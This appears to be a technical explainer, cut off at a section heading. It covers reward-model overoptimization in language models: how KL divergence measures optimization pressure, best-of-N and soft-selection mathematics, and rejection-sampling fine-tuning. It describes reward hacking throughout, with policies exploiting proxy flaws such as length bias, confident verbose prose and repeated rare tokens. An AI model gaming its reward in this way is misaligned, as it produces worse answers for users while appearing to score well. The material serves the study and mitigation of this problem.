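# Measuring optimization pressure on a reward model: best-of-N, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GRPO and PPO

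## Reward models, overoptimization and the meaning of optimization pressure

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, which defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. Developers can rarely write down a formula for what makes a response better, but they can ask people which of two responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that builds on such comparisons. Developers first use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and then optimize the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Researchers call the language model a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call the model before this optimization the *reference policy*.

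Optimizing against a reward model improves responses up to a point. Past that point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call *overoptimization*. Where the point lies depends partly on the quality of the reward model and partly on how hard the procedure optimizes against it. Researchers measure this optimization pressure in several ways that do not agree.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

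The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard training. Each example consists of a prompt, a response that the judge chose and a response that the judge rejected. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

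P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers normally make only one pass through the data, because the model can memorize the examples on further passes.

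Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The judge compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the loss either. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does a difference between two reward models' average scores, such as 2.3 and −0.7.

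The scale is a little better defined, since a one-point difference should correspond to odds of about 2.7 to 1, but this holds only if the labels are as noisy as the formula assumes. If the labels always favour the better response, even when it is only slightly better, training can reduce the loss just by stretching all the differences, and each point then represents too small a difference in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) corrected both problems after training their reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI paper that most later measurements build on. They shifted every reward model so that the reference policy's average score was zero, scaled the scores of the model that served as ground truth to unit variance, and rescaled the others using labels that expressed degrees of confidence. Subtracting one model's score from another's is meaningless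 without some such adjustment.

### Why the scores go wrong

A reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons and has to generalize from them to everything else. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved with more data beyond that threshold. Labels can also be systematically wrong, for instance when people choose an answer that only looks right.

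The most important errors here occur when the reward model rewards features that correlate with quality in the training data but don't themselves make a response better. For example, if longer answers were usually the better ones in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, even when more words no longer help. Lambert gives two further examples: verbose, confident-sounding prose that scores highly without being more useful, and rare tokens whose repetition raises the score through some accident of training. Such a flaw does little harm as long as the reference policy seldom produces the responses that trigger it. Optimization makes those responses more common because it favors high-scoring responses, whether or not they are good.

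Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones. The problem is the proxy reward itself, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

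### Making the decline measurable

Seeing overoptimization requires plotting two curves against the same horizontal axis. The *proxy reward*, the score being optimized, rises throughout. True quality also rises at first, but more slowly, then levels off and falls. The proxy curve takes almost no effort to draw, but the quality curve would require a large batch of new human judgements at every point, because the differences between neighbouring points are small.

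In a 2022 paper described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one model and used the other to evaluate it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. However, two models trained on halves of the same data will share many of their errors, so the second model is a weak check on the first.

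Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-N sampling and with the training algorithm PPO. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most of these runs. They measured the gold reward at every stage, which required only running the 6-billion-parameter model.

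Their paper gives an example of best-of-N with a small proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With thirty thousand, it was a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward varies this erratically on a single prompt, and its smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

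Gao and colleagues argue in the same paper that the fall in gold reward needs a separate explanation from the widening gap. Suppose the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy reward would then select partly for noise. If noise and gold reward had equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward. The *proxy-gold gap* would grow without end, but gold reward would never fall. Because gold reward does fall, the proxy's errors cannot follow this pattern throughout. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall comes from responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality has weakened.

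They acknowledge that the design is limited because the gold model is not a person. The experiment doesn't capture any difference between human labels and what people actually want. The proxy and gold models also shared the GPT-3 architecture and may have shared blind spots. If so, the measured decline would understate the one that human judges would see.

Later work has mostly used the same design at a larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. They also repeated the experiment with realistic label noise, which flipped about a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, and left training a policy to future work.

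### Four ways of pushing

Best-of-N sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the model's parameters, and it has to generate the extra samples for every prompt.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects responses in a similar way for a large set of prompts, then trains the model to imitate them. After training, the model needs only one sample per prompt, and developers can repeat the process starting from the new model.

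Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that earned more reward than a second, learned network predicted. It clips each update so that no single step changes the policy much, but many steps can still add up to a large change.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group, so it doesn't need PPO's value network. It keeps PPO's clipped updates. G is different from the n in best-of-n because GRPO learns from every response in the group, including the bad ones.

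### Three things that "pressure" can mean

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation of overoptimization, which is that it results from too much optimization pressure. The term loosely means how strongly a procedure favours responses that the reward model scores highly, but it has no standard unit, and at least three quantities could be used to measure it.

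Pressure can mean how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, for which the standard measure is KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues use the word this way when they treat a limit on KL as a limit on pressure. Pressure can also mean how much the procedure searched, which is n for best-of-N and roughly the number of responses sampled and scored over the run for PPO or GRPO. Or it can mean how high the procedure pushed the proxy reward, a possibility Gao and colleagues raise because the procedure directly optimizes that reward.

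These measures can disagree. If a model always gives the same one-word answer to a question, best-of-100 takes a hundred times as much computation as a single sample, but neither the policy nor the proxy reward changes. If a model is trained to use British instead of American spelling and the reward model scores the two alike, the policy moves a measurable distance with no gain in reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change in the probabilities can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

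Within one method on one setup, the choice among the three measures hardly matters. A larger n in best-of-N increases search, movement and proxy reward together, so any of them can serve as the horizontal axis. When comparing different methods, the choice determines the answer. PPO and best-of-N can look very unequal at the same KL and fairly similar at the same proxy reward, which is why Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

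### KL divergence in numbers

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions. For an optimized policy π and a reference policy π_ref, take each response's *density ratio*, its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. Then take the logarithm, and average over the responses that π produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

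Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the optimized policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and their natural logarithms are 0.588 and −1.609. The average of these logarithms, weighted by the optimized policy's probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

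If the reward model gives A one point and B none, the optimization has raised the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.9. A policy that moved the other way, to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, would have the same KL of 0.368 nats but an expected reward of 0.1. KL measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can serve as a measure of optimization pressure only when something else guarantees that the change went toward high scores.

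The KL divergence also depends on the starting point. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, raising it to 0.9 would have produced a divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much. Making a rare response common adds much more KL than making a common response rare. For the same reason, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, it is 0.511 nats in the first example instead of 0.368. Papers on RLHF nearly always average over the optimized policy's responses, and many call this direction the "reverse KL".

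### Measuring it on a real model

The KL can be summed exactly when there are only two possible responses, but a language model can produce an unlimited number. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain why we shouldn't expect an efficient exact calculation. Researchers instead sample a response from the optimized policy and compute its log-probability under both models by adding up the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The difference between the two totals is the log of that response's density ratio. Averaging this difference over many responses and many prompts gives an estimate of the KL.

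Software often computes KL token by token, and the reported "KL" may then be either the sum over a response or the average per token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state that the KL of whole responses equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token, but some training code reports the average. If a policy differs from its reference by 0.02 nats at a typical token, the sum is 2 nats for a response of 100 tokens and 10 nats for a response of 500, while the average is 0.02 in both cases. The average can also hide a large change at a single token. If a policy changes its first token by 4 nats and does not change the next 399, its answers are thoroughly altered, but the per-token average is only 0.01 nats.

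The distinction between per-token and whole-response KL matters because response length can change during training. Reward models often favour long answers, so a policy under optimization tends to write more, and its whole-response KL grows even if its behaviour at each token has stopped changing. The best-of-N formula gives KL over whole responses, so researchers cannot plot it on the same axis as a per-token figure from a PPO run.

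### Why the axis shows a square root

Most graphs of overoptimization have the square root of KL on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues call it d and fit their laws for gold reward in terms of d. The reason is that KL between two nearby distributions grows with the square of the change, as Schulman (2020) notes in *Approximating KL Divergence*. In the two-response example, raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.082, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the KL. Expected reward rises in proportion to the step, by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A plot of reward against KL would therefore rise steeply and then flatten, for reasons unrelated to the reward model, whereas a plot against the square root starts out nearly straight.

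That argument covers only small changes. For larger ones, Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound. In a model where gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of its reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K). A gain of two standard deviations therefore requires at least two nats, and a gain of four requires at least eight. Real proxy rewards follow this pattern loosely. Gao and colleagues found that they grew roughly in proportion to √KL at high KL, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-N scores well.

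### Noisy and biased estimates

The simplest estimate of the KL, the log of the density ratio, is correct on average but noisy. It can be negative for a single response, although the true KL never is. Schulman named this estimate k1 in a blog post that much of the field's software still follows, and offered two alternatives, k2 and k3. He tested all three on pairs of normal distributions whose KL he could calculate exactly. In the table, w is the density ratio, and the spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

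| Estimator | Value for one sample | Bias at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Spread at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log w | none | 20 | none | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | log w + 1/w − 1 | none | 1.42 | none | 1.7 |

k3 can be much noisier than k1 when a language model has moved far from the original, even though on these numbers it had no bias, little noise and no negative values. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, to write positive film reviews, and estimated its KL from the original over 512 prompts. The true value was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The noise in k3 comes from the term 1/w. Occasionally the tuned model writes a negative review that the original was far more likely to write, which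 makes 1/w so large that this one sample dominates the average. For some prompts the variance has no upper limit. k3 is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low mean here to numerical instability.

Their estimator calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled response, rather than using only the sampled token. It is unbiased, cannot go negative, and reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. It needs the full next-token probabilities from both models, but sampling already computes these for one of them. Studies of overoptimization often involve KLs of several nats or more, so this estimator or a well-averaged k1 seems the safer choice for them, while k3 suits policies close to the reference.

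*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that when two models almost agree, rounding can erase the small differences on which k1, k2 and k3 all depend. Low-precision number formats make this worse. The paper's examples do not test the effect on training, so how much this matters in practice is unknown, but KL estimates from the first few steps of a run, when the policy has barely changed, may be unreliable.

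Using a KL estimate to limit how far the policy moves, and not just to measure it, raises a separate problem. PPO and GRPO commonly include a *KL penalty*, a term with weight β that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from its reference. Training uses the gradient of this term, and a good estimate of KL can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 directly gives a gradient of zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k3 for a single draw gives the gradient of the KL with its two distributions exchanged, which still restrains the policy but leads to a different final trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of KL.

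Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the practical effect in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as is common in PPO, gave the correct gradient and stable training. Differentiating k1 within the loss made training unstable, and putting k3 in the reward made it collapse. Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gave a biased gradient but stable training. The same β, such as 0.05, therefore constrains PPO and GRPO runs differently, and comparing them requires measuring how far each policy moved from the reference model.

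## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the easiest of the four methods to analyse. For long responses, the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy depends only on n, and a few lines of calculus give its value. PPO and GRPO runs require estimating the KL divergence from samples, which adds noise.

### How selection changes the distribution

A response's quantile is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward. The quantile of one random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is the density of the best response's quantile.

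Before selection the density was 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio. With n = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at u = 0.9 becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the top 17% of responses gain probability, and this falls to the top 0.7% with n = 1,000. No response becomes more than n times as likely, whatever its reward model score.

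Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest consequence: a proxy reward that always exceeds the true reward by the same constant selects the same samples, so it can't cause any decline.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the winners, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. Integrating ln u against the winner's density gives −1/n. Therefore

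KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

For large n this is close to ln n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats.

The gain in proxy reward from best-of-N depends on the distribution of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected gain in standard deviations is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that this expected maximum is at most √(2 ln n) and approaches it slowly. The last column below applies the bound from the previous section, √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is the most any policy could gain at that KL.

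| n | KL (nats) | Expected proxy gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

The first three extra samples raise the score by about one standard deviation. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises it by about one more. Best-of-N therefore needs many samples to reach high scores, but it uses KL efficiently, getting 91% to 95% of the possible gain in every row. This puts it close to the *reward-KL frontier*, the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each KL. The frontier is defined by proxy reward, so being near it doesn't indicate how high the gold reward is.

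The KL bound depends heavily on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n when the divergence is averaged over the reference policy's responses instead of the best-of-N policy's. At n = 1,000 that is 992 nats, compared with 5.91 in the usual direction, because selection makes nearly everything the reference policy normally writes extremely rare.

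### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation above treats quantiles as continuous, which assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. Many papers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL and that the true KL can be far lower.

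Their example has two equally likely responses, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best-of-N returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good response, which is twice the original probability. The KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At n = 4, the true KL is 0.459, but the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 0.636. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91, more than eight times the maximum possible KL.

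Beirami and colleagues give the exact best-of-N distribution for the general case with no tied scores. Let F be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than a given response y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n. If no response has a probability above δ, the KL formula overstates the true KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, so it is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. Roughly, this means n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice.

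The KL formula for best-of-N is usually accurate for long answers, because no single response is likely. If a response has 100 tokens and the model never gives any token a probability above 0.8, no response has a probability above about 2 in 10 billion, and the error at n = 1,000 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers, where one response can be very likely. Beirami and colleagues found it loose at n of around 20 when they gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

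The true KL also doesn't always grow smoothly with n. In another of their examples, the highest-scoring of five possible responses has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The KL levels off early, then rises again when n reaches about 10,000 and the samples start to include that response.

They also propose an estimate that needs only ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that selection returned:

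d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · ln([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε)

If ε is much smaller than 1/n, the first part dominates and the estimate reduces to the old formula. If ε is much larger than 1/n, the estimate is close to ln(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives that one response. In the two-response example at n = 4, the estimate is 0.499, much closer to the true KL of 0.459 than the formula's 0.636. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it doesn't fall below the true KL, which is unproven but held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. The estimate can be noisy when the winner is sometimes a common response and sometimes a rare one.

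The same paper bounds the win rate, the probability that best-of-N's response beats a single response from the reference policy according to the score used for selection. Of n + 1 responses drawn from the reference policy, n are best-of-N's candidates and one is the comparison response. Each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability n/(n+1), or slightly less if responses can tie. That is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. The win rate is nearly useless as a measure of pressure beyond small n because it barely changes while the KL and the proxy reward keep rising.

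### The law for gold reward

Gao and colleagues drew one large pool of responses and used it to calculate the expected gold reward for every smaller n, instead of drawing new samples for each n. If a pool of K responses is sorted by proxy reward from lowest to highest, the response of rank j has a C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n) chance of being the best in a random draw of n, where C counts combinations. For a pool of four and n = 2, the top response is chosen half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-2.

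With d standing for the square root of KL, they found that gold reward, measured from the reference policy's average, follows

gold reward = d·(a − b·d)

The coefficient a sets the initial rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to the reference policy's level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak. If the peak is at 2.5 nats, or n of about 32, the law predicts that best-of-128 keeps 94% of the peak gain and that the gain disappears only when n reaches about 60,000. Overshooting the best n by a modest factor loses little gold reward because KL grows so slowly with n.

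Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to the two kinds of error described in the previous section. They attribute the gap between a and the higher slope of the proxy reward to selection for noise, and they attribute b mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count, and b fell as the reward model grew. The size of the policy mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and so gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

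"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the form of its law using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-N up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The law predicted the new results well. This is the best evidence for the law, and few other claims about overoptimization have passed a similar test.

Nobody has derived the law from first principles, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large n, because it implies that gold reward falls to minus infinity. As n grows, the average gold reward actually approaches that of the responses the proxy ranks highest, which may be poor but is finite. The law's good fit also doesn't confirm the KL formula. Gao and colleagues used the formula to calculate KL from n, so the law would fit equally well if the formula overstated the true KL.

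### Other shapes the curve can take

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then the average of Q with the weights derived earlier:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the curve depends more on how Q behaves near the top of the reward model's ranking. At n = 64, 47% of selected responses come from the top 1%, so a reward model that orders the other 99% perfectly can still do badly.

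Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four shapes in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and the table uses the paper's names for them ("reward hacking" is overoptimization). Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) find the same four for problems with right and wrong answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, and give conditions for each. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers supply the highest scores. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, these conditions depend only on the averages and spreads of the two distributions.

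| Shape of true reward as n grows | Higher average score | Wider spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | right answers | right answers |
| Reward hacking (rise, then fall) | right answers | wrong answers |
| Reward grokking (fall, then rise) | wrong answers | right answers |
| Immediate decline | wrong answers | wrong answers |

In the reward-hacking case, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly n* = exp(m²/(2s²)) samples, where m is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. n* is very sensitive to s. If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. If they are 1 and 1.2, it is about 270,000. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore make a limit that matters in practice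 look unreachable, or the reverse.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too broad. In an invented counterexample, the bottom half of responses by proxy reward are worth 0 points, the next 40% are worth 2, the next 9.9% are worth 1 and the top 0.1% are worth 3. The expected true reward is 0.90 at n = 1, rises to 1.54 at n = 4, falls to 1.09 around n = 38 and climbs to 2.26 at n = 1,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the correct condition, that V has no more turning points than Q. A single peak in V is guaranteed only if Q has a single peak or none.

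They also work out which errors make Q start to fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward, which has an upper and a lower limit, plus independent noise. With normal noise, best-of-N improves indefinitely. With Laplace noise, which has somewhat heavier tails, it plateaus. With very heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t, extreme scores are eventually due only to extreme noise, and V falls back to the reference policy's average. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that normal noise alone can't make gold reward fall, but this holds only if the noise is equally large for good and bad responses. If it is largest for bad ones, even normal noise can make best-of-N worse than a random pick. In one simulation where this kind of noise caused a decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

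Real reward models seem to have noisier scores for bad answers. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, in mathematics and programming. Wrong answers scored lower on average, but their scores often varied more than those of right answers. As N increased, accuracy improved steadily in some settings but levelled off or fell in others.

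Gui and colleagues found failures to be much rarer. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with pools of 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of responses was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. One of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, reduced accuracy from the second sample on.

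The two findings are compatible because a small pool can't reveal an error that affects only the highest-ranked responses. An error confined to the top 0.1% of responses can change the result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the reward's range, and its full effect appears only when n is in the thousands. A curve that still rises at n = 32 is therefore good evidence about that pool size, but it provides little evidence about larger ones.

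### Hedging with a smaller n or softer selection

The obvious remedy is to use a smaller n, but another is to keep n the same and select less strictly. *Soft best-of-N* draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a temperature. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and T = 1, the top response is picked 64% of the time and the next one 24%. As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as T grows very large, it approaches a uniformly random pick.

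Unlike ordinary best-of-N, soft selection also has a ceiling on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. As n grows with T fixed, the policy approaches the *exponential tilt*, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(score/T) (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*). The tilt is the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight β = T. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the KL at any n. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL is at most ln[n/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−R/T))], which never exceeds R/T. With R = 1 and T = 0.5, the KL cannot exceed 2 nats, however many samples are drawn.

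Whether the softer rule helps depends on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible policy. If the reward model is perfect, strict selection has the better bound because softening only throws away information. If the reward model has errors, strict selection's bound contains the largest error on any response, since a large enough sample may include that response. Soft selection's bound instead contains a weighted average of the errors, plus a penalty for not always taking the top response. Soft selection has the better bound when the largest error exceeds that average by a margin that depends on how rare the best responses are under the reference policy. Because this compares upper bounds, it doesn't show that soft selection has lower regret whenever the condition holds.

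The experimental results fit the theory. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts that probe for unsafe behaviour, and another language model's judgments served as the ground truth. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a third rule, *Best-of-Poisson*, which sets the number of samples for each prompt to one plus a random Poisson variable with mean μ. Mixing different sample counts brings the resulting distribution very close to an exponential tilt. When the reward is a response's quantile, the KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same expected reward. A single continuous setting, μ, therefore covers almost the whole frontier between reward and KL without any training. The method does not prevent over-optimization by itself, and in their experiments true reward fell at high μ just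 as it did at high n.

The HedgeTune procedure chooses n, μ or T. It needs a set of responses that have proxy scores as well as true scores from human judges or an expensive model, and it searches for the setting at which a small change no longer affects the expected true reward. For soft selection on quantiles, this setting is the temperature at which proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses the rule returns. With more pressure, higher-ranked responses would tend to have lower true reward. If the curve of expected true reward has several turning points, the search may stop at the wrong one.

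They tried this first on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with a true reward constructed to equal the proxy except among the top scores, where it fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected the top 5% of responses, soft selection with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N for n of about 50 or more. They then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger gold model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning the temperature recovered roughly the peak gold reward in cases where gold reward rose and then fell. If the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting left the reference policy unchanged.

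A simple cap on n seems to do about as well as soft selection. Gui and colleagues chose caps on one half of their data and tested them on the other. In the six failing combinations, the caps and a soft rule based on ranks each improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gains were 0.85 points for the caps and 0.68 for the soft rule, a difference within the margin of error. A cap also avoids generating the extra samples, but choosing it this way requires responses whose true quality is known.

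Yano and colleagues avoid that requirement by fitting two bell curves to the proxy scores for each prompt and assuming that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers. They stop sampling once the lower-scoring group has the wider spread and n has passed the estimated n*, but never before 32 samples. Where overoptimization occurred, this method beat ordinary best-of-N with fewer samples. It can't help when wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then treats them as the right ones.

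### A test on robots

The same mathematics applies to outputs other than text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-N to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the scoring simulator, such as misplaced objects or an arm that responded too strongly.

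Across 60 simulated task cases, 43.8% of attempts with one candidate were completed safely. With 75 candidates, this rose to 49.8% with accurate scoring and 47.0% with faulty scoring, so the scoring errors removed about half of the gain but did not reverse it. Some tasks did get worse, such as handing over a soda with noisy object positions, where safe completions fell from five in ten attempts with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75. That comparison uses only ten attempts per setting, and Khattar and colleagues chose the task because it showed the effect.

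With 75 candidates, soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points when the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly, and by about one point when objects were misplaced. These are the best results from four temperatures, and no single temperature was best for every kind of error.

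## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws best-of-N's extra samples during training instead of at inference. If the model learned to imitate the selected samples perfectly, one round would turn it into the best-of-n policy, with the same KL divergence and gold reward. In practice, the imitation is imperfect. Developers also usually run several rounds, which raises the optimization pressure much faster than one would expect from the number of samples.

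### One round

In each round, the current policy generates n responses to every prompt and the reward model scores them. Developers keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tune the policy on these responses with the ordinary next-token loss, which raises the probability of every token in them.

*GUIDE* (2025) used this loop to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write advice on research ideas. The model wrote 16 pieces of advice on each of 1,000 research proposals, and only the highest-scoring piece for each proposal went into the training set. The updated model then started the next round.

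The method became common in 2023. Dong and colleagues published it as RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), and Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 chat models repeatedly on best-of-N samples. ReST (reinforced self-training), also from 2023, kept every response above a score threshold and raised the threshold between training passes.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) shows that minimizing the imitation loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence averaged over the best-of-n policy's responses, and that the minimum is the best-of-n policy itself. The loss has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Only the target limits that movement, so the choice of n sets the intended optimization pressure.

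### Keeping the best or keeping everything good enough

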